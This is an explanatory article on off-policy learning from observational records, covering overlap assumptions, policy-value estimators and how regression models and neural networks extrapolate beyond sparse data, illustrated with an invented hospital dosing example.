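# How learned models fail where training data are sparse, and what is gained by limiting decisions to well-supported cases

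## Support, overlap and decision rules learned from past data

Off-policy learning uses records of how others made a repeated decision to find a better rule for making it. Hospitals keep such records about doses, and online shops keep them about the products they show customers. Each record contains facts about the case, the decision made, and the outcome. The method involves no new experiments, so the learner depends on choices that other people or machines made by their own criteria.

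Each record of a past decision shows the result of only the option chosen. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives a medical example, in which hospital records show how patients fared on the treatments they received but not how they would have fared on the alternatives. A regression model trained on these records will still predict an outcome for any patient under any treatment, including pairings that never occurred. How reliable those predictions are as a basis for a decision rule depends on which pairings the records contain.

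### One hospital's records

In an invented example, a hospital has given a drug to 1,000 patients and recorded each patient's age and blood pressure. These features are the covariates, x. The dose is the action, t, and the outcome, Y, is a recovery score between 0 and 100, measured a month later. Doctors gave a high dose to half of the patients aged 80 or under and to none of those over 80.

| | Low dose | High dose |
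|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or under | 400 patients, mean score 60 | 400 patients, mean score 70 |
| Over 80 | 200 patients, mean score 50 | no patients |

The doctors' practice is the logging policy, the rule, written or unwritten, by which they chose the recorded actions. The support of the data is the set of combinations of covariates and actions that occur under this policy. A combination is well supported if it occurs often enough to learn from, and predicting for a combination outside the support is extrapolation.

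To compare doses, statisticians give each patient a potential outcome Y(t) for every dose t, the score the patient would reach on that dose. The hospital observes only one of these outcomes for each patient. An outcome model μ̂(t, x) is a learned estimate of μ(t, x), the mean of Y(t) among patients with covariates x. A policy π maps covariates to an action, and its policy value V(π) = E[Y(π(X))] is the mean outcome if everybody followed it. A policy's regret is the value of the best possible policy minus its own value. *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions for settings such as mechanical ventilation, where the action is a pair of continuous quantities (breaths per minute and the volume of each breath). The plug-in policy, the simplest policy to derive from an outcome model, chooses the action with the highest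 prediction for each patient, as if the predictions were true.

In the invented hospital, a policy that gives the high dose to patients up to age 80 and the low dose to older patients has a value of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. Giving everyone the high dose has a value of 56 + 0.2m, where m is the mean score that patients over 80 would reach on the high dose. The records contain no information about m. If m is above 50, giving everyone the high dose is the better policy. If the drug damages old kidneys and m is 30, that policy has a value of 62 and a regret of 4 points.

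### Three assumptions

Past data can answer a "what if" question of this kind under three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the dose the patient actually received. This would fail if "high dose" covered several regimes. No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same covariates, the choice of dose was unrelated to their potential outcomes. This would fail if doctors reserved the high dose for patients who looked robust and never recorded that impression. Overlap, also known as positivity or common support, means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every dose.

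Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, trace where each assumption enters. The mean outcome if everyone received dose t is

E[Y(t)] = Σₓ E[Y(t) | X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[Y(t) | T = t, X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[Y | T = t, X = x] · P(X = x).

The top line averages over the kinds of patient. The middle line replaces all patients of a kind with those who received dose t, which is valid if there is no unmeasured confounding and such patients exist. Consistency then lets us replace potential outcomes with recorded ones. For the high dose after 80, the middle line contains the mean score of an empty group, which is undefined.

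Overlap therefore fails in the hospital even if the other two assumptions hold. More records from the same doctors wouldn't help. Ten thousand patients would include about 2,000 over 80, all on the low dose, so the hospital would know the figure of 50 more precisely but would learn nothing about m.

Applied researchers often leave the positivity assumption unstated. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a scoping review, found that 54 of 79 studies (68%) did not mention positivity, while 25 (32%) did not mention the assumption about unmeasured confounding.

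### Propensity scores, weak and strong overlap

The propensity score is the probability that a patient with covariates x received a given action. In the hospital, it is 0.5 for the high dose up to age 80 and 0 after that. When the dose varies continuously, the probability of any exact dose is zero, so the generalised propensity score uses a density f(t, x) instead. It measures how concentrated the recorded doses are around t among patients with covariates similar to x. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units of the dose.

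Schweisthal and colleagues define overlap as f(t, x) > ε for every patient and every dose, where f is the propensity. Overlap is weak when ε = 0, so that every dose is possible, however improbable, and strong when ε > 0, which keeps the propensity above a fixed positive minimum.

The floor matters because data are finite. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain that, for a treatment patients either get or don't get, weak overlap is enough to determine the average effect in principle. But it doesn't guarantee that the error of an estimate will shrink at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, unless the analyst also assumes something about the shape of the outcome function. Their formula for the lowest achievable variance divides the variance of treated patients' outcomes by the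 propensity score, which multiplies it by 2 at a propensity of 0.5 and by 100 at 0.01.

Strong overlap is also more demanding than it looks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a single covariate that is normally distributed among both the treated and the untreated. Strong overlap fails unless the two distributions are identical, because otherwise one group outnumbers the other by a ratio that grows without limit in the tails. Adding covariates makes the condition even harder to meet.

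### Unfamiliar patients and untried doses

The empty cell in the hospital's table represents a kind of patient the hospital has treated, but never at that dose. Records can also lack a kind of patient altogether. If the hospital treats only adults, its records contain no outcomes for a six-year-old at any dose.

A check of propensity scores can fail to flag the child, because the propensity model is itself a regression and so extrapolates too. If younger adults in the data got the high dose half of the time, the model may well return 0.5 for a six-year-old. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) therefore define the region of overlap by two requirements. The patient must lie in the smallest region of covariates that holds a chosen share of the study population, and each action must have a propensity above a floor for that patient.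 They set the share below 100 per cent to leave out distant outliers, and because a normally distributed covariate has no upper or lower limit, so the full support would exclude nobody.

How much overlap is needed depends on the question. Oberst et al. and Zivich et al. agree that estimating the value of a given policy requires support only for the actions it would take. The hospital can estimate the value of "high dose up to 80, low dose after" because both parts occur in its records. Learning a policy requires more overlap because it involves comparing many candidates. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out that if the candidates come from a flexible class such as a neural network, the usual guarantees require every action to have had a chance of being chosen in every case. They consider this unrealistic for a recommender system with a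 large catalogue, which may only ever show a small percentage of its items. Because regret compares a policy with the best possible one, an untried action may also affect the regret of a policy that never takes it.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

A cell may be empty because of a structural gap, where the action is impossible or forbidden for that kind of case, or a chance gap, where the action was possible but nobody in the sample happened to receive it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives an example of a structural gap from treatment guidelines, under which patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs.

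An analyst can't always tell from the records alone whether a gap is structural or due to chance. Zivich and colleagues print a table of 246 people in which 15 share one combination of two covariates, and all 15 took the action under study. Such people may have no alternative in the population, or 1 per cent of them may go without the action, in which case a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person about 86 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart takes background knowledge, such as whether a hospital protocol exists. The distinction is not always sharp. Patients with a known penicillin allergy sometimes get penicillin by mistake, so their probability of getting it is slightly above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still treat the gap as structural.

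More data can fill a gap that arose by chance, but not a structural one. If doctors in the invented hospital would give the high dose to one in a hundred patients over 80, there is a 13 per cent chance that a sample of 200 such patients would include none who got it. Ten thousand hospital records would contain about 20 patients over 80 who did. If a protocol forbids the dose for these patients, however, more records will not fill the gap. In Zivich and colleagues' terms, a structural gap is a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine the answer, and a chance gap is a problem of estimability, meaning that the available sample does not determine it.

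Even chance gaps don't all disappear with a larger sample. When a covariate such as age is continuous, hardly any two patients match exactly, so every sample has gaps. A statistical model fills them from neighbouring cases by assuming how neighbours resemble each other. Zivich and colleagues show how much the results can depend on that assumption by fitting different models to the same small table of data. A logistic regression in which the two covariates act independently estimates usable propensities for all groups. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) gives similar figures if each final branch must hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can return a probability of exactly zero for one group, which makes the calculation fail.

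### Two ways to estimate a policy's value

Dudík and colleagues describe two basic estimators. The direct method takes each recorded patient, asks the outcome model for the prediction under the action the policy would choose, and averages:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ).

Inverse propensity weighting uses no outcome model. It keeps the patients whose recorded action agrees with the policy, and divides each outcome by the estimated propensity p̂ of that action:

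V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[tᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · yᵢ / p̂(tᵢ | xᵢ).

A patient who received an action that half of similar patients received counts twice, and so stands in for one who did not.

With full overlap and known propensities, weighting is less prone to bias than the direct method. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification data sets. For each example, they revealed the loss for only one randomly drawn label, with every label having the same known probability of being drawn. The weighted estimates were unbiased, while the direct method, using a linear model that fitted the losses poorly, had a much larger bias. However, the direct method has low variance, whereas the variance of weighting grows as propensities shrink. A lone patient over 80 who had received the high dose at a propensity of 0.01 would count as a hundred patients, and that one score could swing the result.

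Without overlap, both methods fail, but in different ways. In the hospital example, suppose the outcome model adds an effect of age to an effect of dose. It fits the three filled cells exactly if the high dose adds 10 points and being over 80 subtracts 10. It therefore predicts 60 for the empty cell. Suppose the true figure is 30.

| Policy | True value | Direct method | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
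| Low dose for everyone | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| High dose up to 80, low dose after | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| High dose for everyone | 62 | 68 | 56 |

The direct method ranks the high dose for everyone as the best policy because of its prediction for a cell that contains no patients. A model that predicted 30 for that cell would fit the records equally well and would reverse the ranking. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) describes the general case, in which a region of covariates contains only treated or only untreated people, so the analyst has to extrapolate the missing group's outcome function from other regions.

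Weighting goes wrong because patients over 80 drop out of the sum. If the formula is written over all patients, it divides by zero for this group. The version above, which sums over matching patients only, avoids the division but counts them as if they had scored 0. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is the negative of the expected outcome on the unsupported actions, here −0.2 × 30 = −6. The error is on the cautious side only because 0 is the worst score on this scale. If the hospital had instead recorded points lost, from −100 to 0, the missing patients would count as perfect recoveries. The estimates would then be −24 for giving everyone the high dose and −34 for the better policy, which reverses their ranking.

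Sachdeva and colleagues make the same point with rewards between −1 and 0. A policy that has an average reward of −0.7 and chooses unsupported actions 60 per cent of the time can look as good as one with an average reward of −0.1, even with infinite data. The usual remedies for extreme weights, such as capping them, don't address this because the error is bias, not variance. Trimming avoids the calculation by dropping cases with extreme propensity scores, which changes the population the answer applies to.

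Dudík and colleagues combine both estimators in a *doubly robust* one, which starts from the outcome model's predictions and corrects them using the weighted errors for patients whose recorded action matches the policy's. It is accurate if either the outcome model or the propensity model is accurate. But there are no recorded errors for patients over 80 on the high dose, so their estimate remains the outcome model's prediction of 60.

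## What different regression models predict beyond their data

In the invented hospital, the additive model predicts a score of 60 for the empty cell, patients over 80 on the high dose. A regression tree predicts 70 from the same records. The tree sorts cases into groups by yes-or-no questions and predicts the mean of each group. It starts with the question that removes the most squared error, which here is dose (42,667 points, against 36,000 for age). Everyone in the high-dose group is 80 or under, so the tree can't divide that group by age, and it predicts 70 for anyone on the high dose. If it had started with age, it would have predicted 50, the mean for patients over 80, who were all on the low dose. All three models match the recorded means exactly, so they disagree about the empty cell only because they have different forms.

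### Three readings and an unseen dose

The same thing happens with a continuous dose. Suppose the true mean outcome at dose t is

f(t) = 6.75 t²(1 − t).

The outcome is 0 without the drug, rises to a peak of 1 at dose t = 2/3, and falls back to 0 at t = 1. Researchers have measured it only at the low doses t = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, where they found 0, 0.216 and 0.648, and they want to predict it at t = 1.

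The readings rise by 0.216 and then by 0.432, with no sign of a peak. At t = 1, the true value is 0, but a quadratic through all three points, q(t) = 2.7t² + 0.54t, predicts 3.24. A straight line through the last two points predicts 1.94, and a constant equal to the last reading predicts 0.65.

Within the range of the data, the quadratic is very good. Its error is

f(t) − q(t) = −6.75 t(t − 0.2)(t − 0.4),

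which never exceeds 0.021 in size between 0 and 0.4. At t = 1 the same formula gives −3.24, an error more than 150 times as large. Testing the model on extra readings between 0 and 0.4 would reveal only the small error. Nor can the three readings rule out any value at t = 1. Adding c · t(t − 0.2)(t − 0.4) to the quadratic leaves it unchanged at the three measured doses, whatever the number c, but moves the prediction at t = 1 by 0.48c.

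Real readings also contain noise, and extrapolation magnifies it. The quadratic's prediction is a weighted sum of the three readings. The weight on each reading is the value at t = 1 of the quadratic that equals 1 at that reading's dose and 0 at the other two doses:

- reading at 0: (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.4) / [(0 − 0.2)(0 − 0.4)] = 0.48 / 0.08 = 6
- reading at 0.2: (1 − 0)(1 − 0.4) / [(0.2 − 0)(0.2 − 0.4)] = 0.6 / (−0.04) = −15
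- reading at 0.4: (1 − 0)(1 − 0.2) / [(0.4 − 0)(0.4 − 0.2)] = 0.8 / 0.08 = 10

If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction has a standard deviation of σ√(6² + 15² + 10²) = σ√361 = 19σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.05. If the readings happen to equal their true values, the textbook 95% interval is 3.24 ± 1.96 × 0.95, or about 1.4 to 5.1.

The interval excludes the true value of 0. Its calculation accounts for noise in the readings but assumes that the true curve is a quadratic. A model is "confidently wrong" when its interval misses the truth because the calculation assumes that the model's form is right. More data of the same kind would make this worse by narrowing the interval, to about 3.05 to 3.43 with 100 readings at each of the three doses.

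Knowing the right form wouldn't help much here. With a fourth reading at t = 0.3, the researchers could fit a cubic, and without noise it would predict exactly 0 at t = 1. But that prediction weights the four readings by −14, 105, −160 and 70, which multiplies the noise by 204. The 95% interval would run from about −20 to 20, too wide to help choose a dose.

### Polynomials and splines

The table gives the predictions of several common models at t = 1, based on the three original readings and a noise level of 0.05.

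| Model | Rule beyond the data | Prediction at t = 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic or truncated-power spline | continues the last polynomial | 3.24 | 1.4 to 5.1 |
| B-spline | drops to zero | 0 | no width |
| Natural cubic spline | straight line | 2.11 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Line through the last two readings | straight line | 1.94 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Regression tree, one reading per group | constant | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
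| Gaussian process, length-scale 0.2 | returns to its prior mean, 0 | 0.01 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| Gaussian process, length-scale 1 | returns to 0, but further out | 1.37 | 0.7 to 2.0 |

Far from the data, the highest power in a polynomial outgrows all the others. A quadratic ends up growing with the square of the dose and a cubic with the cube. The sign of the highest power's coefficient determines whether the curve goes up or down.

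A spline is a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at chosen points, called knots. In the truncated-power form, one of two common ways to write a spline, a cubic spline is an ordinary cubic plus one term for each knot. The term for a knot κ is zero up to κ and proportional to (t − κ)³ after it. Past the last knot, the sum of the ordinary cubic and these terms is itself a cubic, so the prediction grows like one.

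B-splines build the same curve from overlapping bumps, each covering a few neighbouring intervals between knots. Between the outer knots, the bumps add up to 1 at every dose, and least squares gives the same fitted curve as the truncated-power form. Outside them, every bump is zero, so the prediction is zero too. In the example, a quadratic spline without inner knots predicts 3.24 at t = 1 in truncated-power form and 0 in B-spline form, though the two are identical up to t = 0.4.

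The B-spline's prediction of 0 is correct only by luck. If the researchers had recorded the same outcome on a scale that starts at 10, the true value at t = 1 would be 10, and the B-spline would still predict 0. At t = 0.5, just past the data, the B-spline is wrong by 0.84, while the quadratic is wrong by 0.10. The B-spline's textbook interval has no width because the prediction no longer depends on the readings. Some software extends the last polynomial piece of a B-spline instead of predicting 0, so analysts need to check which rule their program follows. The same choice arises for splines inside neural networks.

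A natural cubic spline has no curvature at its outer knots and continues as a straight line beyond them. In the example, its slope at the last reading is 2.43. Its prediction at t = 1 gives the readings weights of 0.75, −4.5 and 4.75, so it multiplies the noise by 6.6, compared with 19 for the quadratic. Straight tails are therefore much less sensitive to noise than quadratic ones, and some methods are designed to produce them, but they are still an assumption about doses that nobody has tried.

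Harada and Ogawa (2026), in *Prognosis-equivalent mapping of clinical measurements via survival analysis*, tested natural splines outside their data in simulations. Their method translates a measurement such as tumour diameter from one kind of patient to another by finding the diameter that carries the same prognosis. One version uses a measurement of 0 as the reference point for each patient's risk. No simulated measurements lie near 0, so this version relies on the spline's extrapolation. The other version needs no reference point. In a scenario with a curved relationship and 2,000 patients, using the reference point raised the spline's root-mean-square error from 0.31 to 0.70 and the average width of its 95% intervals from 1.06 to 2.48.

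Harada and Ogawa say the anchored spline suffers from bias and under-coverage, meaning that its intervals contain the truth too rarely. But their results for models without treatment mostly don't show under-coverage. The anchored intervals contained the truth 97 per cent of the time in the curved scenario, and 92 to 98 per cent across all the scenarios with splines. Coverage fell to 64 per cent in one setting, where a band had to contain the truth at every point at once, but it was the same without an anchor. Extrapolation roughly doubled the spline's errors, and its intervals widened to match. The simulations may have suited natural splines, since the true relationships were straight or nearly straight close to 0.

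Harada and Ogawa also fitted a simpler model, linear in the measurement, in the same curved scenario, and it did much worse. With the anchor, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85 per cent of the time with 500 patients, 74 per cent with 1,000 and 62 per cent with 2,000. Without the anchor, the figures were 94, 93 and 90 per cent. The extra patients narrowed the intervals around a wrong value, as extra readings do for the quadratic.

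### Trees, forests and Gaussian processes

The last group in a regression tree has no upper limit, so the tree predicts the same value for every dose beyond the data. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the records. With only three readings, 8 of 27 resamples leave out the one at t = 0.4, so a forest of fully grown trees would predict 0.51 at t = 1. Since a forest averages recorded outcomes, it can never predict more than the highest of them. This rules out errors like the quadratic's 3.24, but it also prevents a forest from continuing a real upward trend.

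A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as a random draw from a family of curves in which outcomes at nearby doses are correlated. The kernel, k, states how strongly. It is stationary if it depends only on the distance between two doses. The prediction at dose t is

m(t) = m₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ k(t − tᵢ),

where m₀ is the prior mean (the prediction before seeing any data) and the numbers aᵢ come from the readings. With the usual kernels, k shrinks to zero as the distance grows. Far from the data, only m₀ is left, and the interval returns to the width it had before any data came in.

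The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades, and so what distance from the data counts as far. The table uses the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between doses, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. If ℓ = 0.2, the dose t = 1 is three length-scales from the nearest reading, and the interval is suitably wide. If ℓ = 1, the same dose counts as close to the data, and the interval of 0.7 to 2.0 excludes the true value. Analysts often choose the length-scale that makes the observed readings most probable. The three readings are about 1.7 times as probable under ℓ = 1 as under ℓ = 0.2, so of these two settings this criterion would favour ℓ = 1, even though its interval is too narrow to include the true value.

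More data don't necessarily fix this either. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin and a model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 8/7. If the odds start even, they reach almost 800 to 1 after 50 heads and 50 tails. The model's average prediction is close to the true 0.5 after a few tosses and then moves away from it. The paper reports a similar effect when a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel has to learn a sudden step, and its fit gets worse as the data accumulate.

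### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper. The function has finitely many folds, so it eventually becomes straight in any direction, but this alone doesn't determine how soon that happens or what the slope will be.

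Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a more precise result. Take a direction v from the origin and a point at distance s along it. As s grows, the change in the network's prediction f over a further step h satisfies

f((s + h)v) − f(sv) → β · h,

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the slope within ε of β, s needs to be of order 1/ε, so the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/s. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel regime". This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by infinitely small steps of gradient descent.

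Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks behave the same way, even close to the data. They trained networks of different depths and widths, with different learning rates and batch sizes, on several nonlinear functions. They then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, and the lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in every case. Because these predictions were nearly linear, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is straight along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings.

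Linear functions were the main success, though even these require the right data. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere if some connected part of the training distribution contains a point in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they held one input constant or allowed some inputs to take only positive or only negative values. An ordinary linear regression requires only that no input be a linear combination of the others. Missing combinations of features violate the network's condition. In the hospital, with the average patient and dose as the origin, the data contain no point in the direction of "older and higher dose", where the empty cell lies.

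A network can also be unpredictable in a gap between data points. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small ReLU networks, identical except for their random seed, to tell the input 0 from the input 1, with no other inputs in the data. All the networks classified 0 and 1 correctly, but they disagreed widely about the values in between. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions in the gap much more consistent.

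In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured how the type of hidden unit affects a network's predictions outside its training range. They trained networks with one layer of 64 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and all of them fitted the curve almost exactly in that range. Beyond 3, a ReLU network that continues with the curve's final slope of about 6 predicts roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts about 27 when the true value is 36, and the error grows as x increases.

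A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, made predictions that also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both plateaus are well above the last observed value, since x² is 9 at the edge of the data. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, go flat on one side and become straight on the other. Because a network normally contains units facing both ways, the predictions grew without limit on both sides in 14 of 15 GELU networks. At x = 200, one of these networks predicted about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

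In other experiments on the same curve, Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points for ReLU networks from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of folds in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points improved the placement of the folds inside the range, but there are no training points outside it to determine where folds should go.

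The paper argues that extrapolation succeeds under two conditions. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must reveal which function it is. A ReLU network trained across the corner of |x| meets both conditions and extrapolates with almost no error. A network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth meets only the first. The paper extends this argument to deep learning in general, but tests on small networks with one input fall far short of establishing that. For dose-response curves, though, the conditions match what Xu and colleagues found. They also found that networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh curve well when the training range was wide enough, but failed on other functions.

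### Deep networks that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of deep networks tended to move towards a single value as inputs became less like the training data. This value was close to the constant prediction that would minimise the training loss, which for squared loss is the mean outcome in the training data.

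The study covered eight data sets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included blurred photographs, sketches in place of photos, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure the size of each shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant it always could. They trained each network five times and measured how far its predictions were from the best constant prediction. This distance generally fell as the score rose. For one data set, Amazon reviews, they kept only the shifted reviews the model misclassified. That probably exaggerates the trend, since models tend to be less sure of the cases they get wrong.

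Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming signal by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training signals lie. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so it shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output produced by the remaining biases was close to the best constant.

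Images of digits that the researchers had altered to mislead the network were an exception. They produced larger signals than normal images did, and predictions further from the constant. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photos. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the photos were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the speckles as wrinkles.

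Rocha and colleagues reconcile this drift with straight-line extrapolation by proposing that the two occur in different settings. They expect runaway predictions from regression networks with few input variables, no limit on the output and no normalisation layers (which rescale signals inside the network). They expect drift when the outputs are probabilities, the network has normalisation layers, or there are many input variables. Kang and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. They saw similar shrinking of signals in networks with and without normalisation, and drift in models trained with squared loss, whose outputs have no limit.

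How an input differs from the training data probably matters more. In the theorem, the input grows along a fixed direction, and the signal through the ReLU units grows with it. A blurred photo or a sketch has pixel values in roughly the same range as the training images, but its pattern no longer matches what the weights respond to. Kang and colleagues' theory of the drift also assumes inputs of limited size. On this reading, predictions should follow a straight line as a dose rises above the recorded range, and should drift when a scan is unlike any in the training data. Neither study tested a network that takes a scan and a dose together.

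When a model's predictions drift towards a constant, decisions can become safer or more dangerous, depending on the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer in a ten-class image task, where the reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward was −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As the images got noisier, the predictions moved towards these averages, so choosing the answer with the highest predicted reward led to abstaining more often. An ordinary classifier, which had no reason to abstain in training, almost never abstained.

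For a model trained on past decisions, the constant for each action is the mean outcome among the cases that received it. In the invented hospital, that is 70 for the high dose and about 57 for the low dose, partly because the doctors gave the high dose only to younger patients. If a network's predictions drifted towards these values, a plug-in policy would give the high dose to the patients least like those in the records. Rocha and colleagues point out that people may also be less suspicious of a plausible value such as 70 than of an extreme one extrapolated along a slope.

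## Neural networks with spline components

The simplest neural network for dose-response adds the dose to the covariates as one more input. This works poorly when there are many covariates. Schweisthal and colleagues used cancer data with 4,000 gene measurements per patient. If all inputs have the same scale and the network starts with random weights of similar size, a single dose input accounts for about 1/4,001 of the variation in each hidden unit's signal. Training can increase the dose's influence, but Schweisthal and colleagues warn that its estimated effect can still shrink towards zero.

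Some networks therefore treat the dose separately. The covariates pass through the network as usual, but the dose determines the weights of the last part, called the head. A spline head is one whose weights are spline functions of the dose.

### From separate heads to spline weights

DRNet, an earlier design, divides the dose range into blocks, trains a separate head for each, and feeds the dose into every hidden layer. This gives the dose a strong influence, but the predicted curve jumps at the boundaries between blocks because two nearly identical doses can fall under heads with different weights.

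In *VCNet and Functional Targeted Regularization for Learning Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2021) replaced the separate heads with one head whose weights change smoothly. Their varying coefficient network (VCNet) works in two stages.

The first stage turns the covariates x into a list of features z. It learns these features by predicting which dose each patient received, estimating the density of doses given x at evenly spaced points and interpolating between them. It is trained this way because, under the usual assumptions, this density, called the generalised propensity score, contains all the information in x needed to estimate the average effect of a dose.

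The second stage, the head, predicts the outcome from z. With one hidden layer, the prediction is

μ̂(t, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) · ReLU(bᵢ(t) · z),

where aᵢ(t) and bᵢ(t) are the weights at dose t. Each single weight θ(t) is a sum of fixed basis functions φ₁, …, φ_L:

θ(t) = c₁φ₁(t) + c₂φ₂(t) + … + c_Lφ_L(t).

Training adjusts the coefficients c and fits both stages together by minimising the squared error of the predicted outcomes plus a penalty for assigning low density to the recorded doses. At any fixed dose, the head is an ordinary network. A small change in dose changes every weight slightly, so the predicted curve has no jumps.

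The same formula covers DRNet's separate heads. If each φ equals 1 inside one block and 0 elsewhere, every weight is constant within a block and jumps at its edge. Nie and colleagues therefore describe DRNet as a special case of VCNet with a poor choice of basis functions.

VCNet with five basis functions estimated the average dose-response curve more accurately than DRNet with five blocks. On simulated data, VCNet's mean squared error was 0.018, against 0.042 for DRNet. On two data sets with real covariates and simulated doses and outcomes, the errors were 0.189 for VCNet and 0.316 for DRNet on the first, and 0.028 and 0.183 on the second.

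These scores barely measure accuracy at rare doses, because the error measure weights each dose by how common it is. A network can be badly wrong about a dose that almost nobody received and still score well. The theory behind VCNet also assumes strong overlap.

### Heads for several doses

Many treatments combine several doses, and the effect of one may depend on another. One option is a separate head for each dose, but Schweisthal and colleagues object that this captures only the effect of each dose by itself. Their network, DCNet, uses a single head. With two doses, each of its weights is

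θ(t₁, t₂) = Σⱼ Σₖ βⱼₖ · ψⱼ(t₁) · ψₖ(t₂),

where the ψ are spline basis functions. This is a tensor product: it multiplies every basis function of the first dose by every basis function of the second and gives each product its own coefficient. A product such as "high first dose, high second dose" can then have an effect that neither dose has alone. The resulting surface is smooth, which helps the network to interpolate between sparse records.

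DCNet uses B-splines of degree two with inner knots at 1/3 and 2/3, on doses scaled from 0 to 1. This gives 5 basis functions for one dose, 25 for two, 125 for three and almost 10 million for ten. Each weight in the head needs one coefficient per basis function. For large numbers of doses, Schweisthal and colleagues therefore use several heads that take three doses each, assuming that no more than three doses interact at a time.

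### A coefficient with almost no data

The last of the five basis functions is zero up to t = 2/3 and equals (3t − 2)² above it. At t = 1 the other four are zero, so every weight in the head equals its last coefficient.

Suppose the data stop at t = 0.75, where the last function has a value of only 0.0625. If a weight is wrong by 0.1 at that dose and the last coefficient absorbs the whole error, the coefficient is wrong by 0.1 / 0.0625 = 1.6. The error then grows with the function:

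| Dose | Last basis function | Error in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 0.75 (end of the data) | 0.0625 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.6 |

Such an error is likely because the data contain little information about this coefficient. With doses spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, only one record in nine lies above 2/3. The precision of a least-squares coefficient depends on the average squared value of the function it multiplies. Here that average is 768 times smaller than it would be if the same number of doses were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

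A head with a hidden layer compounds these errors because it multiplies the weights together. For example, if one hidden unit has z = 1 and true weights a = b = 1 at every dose, the correct prediction is always 1. If both weights are too high by 0.1 at t = 0.75, the network predicts 1.1² = 1.21. At t = 1, both weights are 2.6, and it predicts 2.6² = 6.76. The prediction error grows about 27 times, from 0.21 to 5.76, while the error in each weight grows 16 times, from 0.1 to 1.6.

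If the data stop at 2/3 or below, the last basis function is zero for every record. No record then affects its coefficient, which stays at its initial value unless regularisation pulls it towards zero. For example, a weight may need to equal 1 at every dose. Training can set the first four coefficients correctly, but if the last one is zero, the weight above 2/3 is 1 − (3t − 2)², which falls to 0.94 at t = 0.75 and to 0 at t = 1. The spline is defined at these doses, so its design does not reveal that the top third of its range contains no training data.

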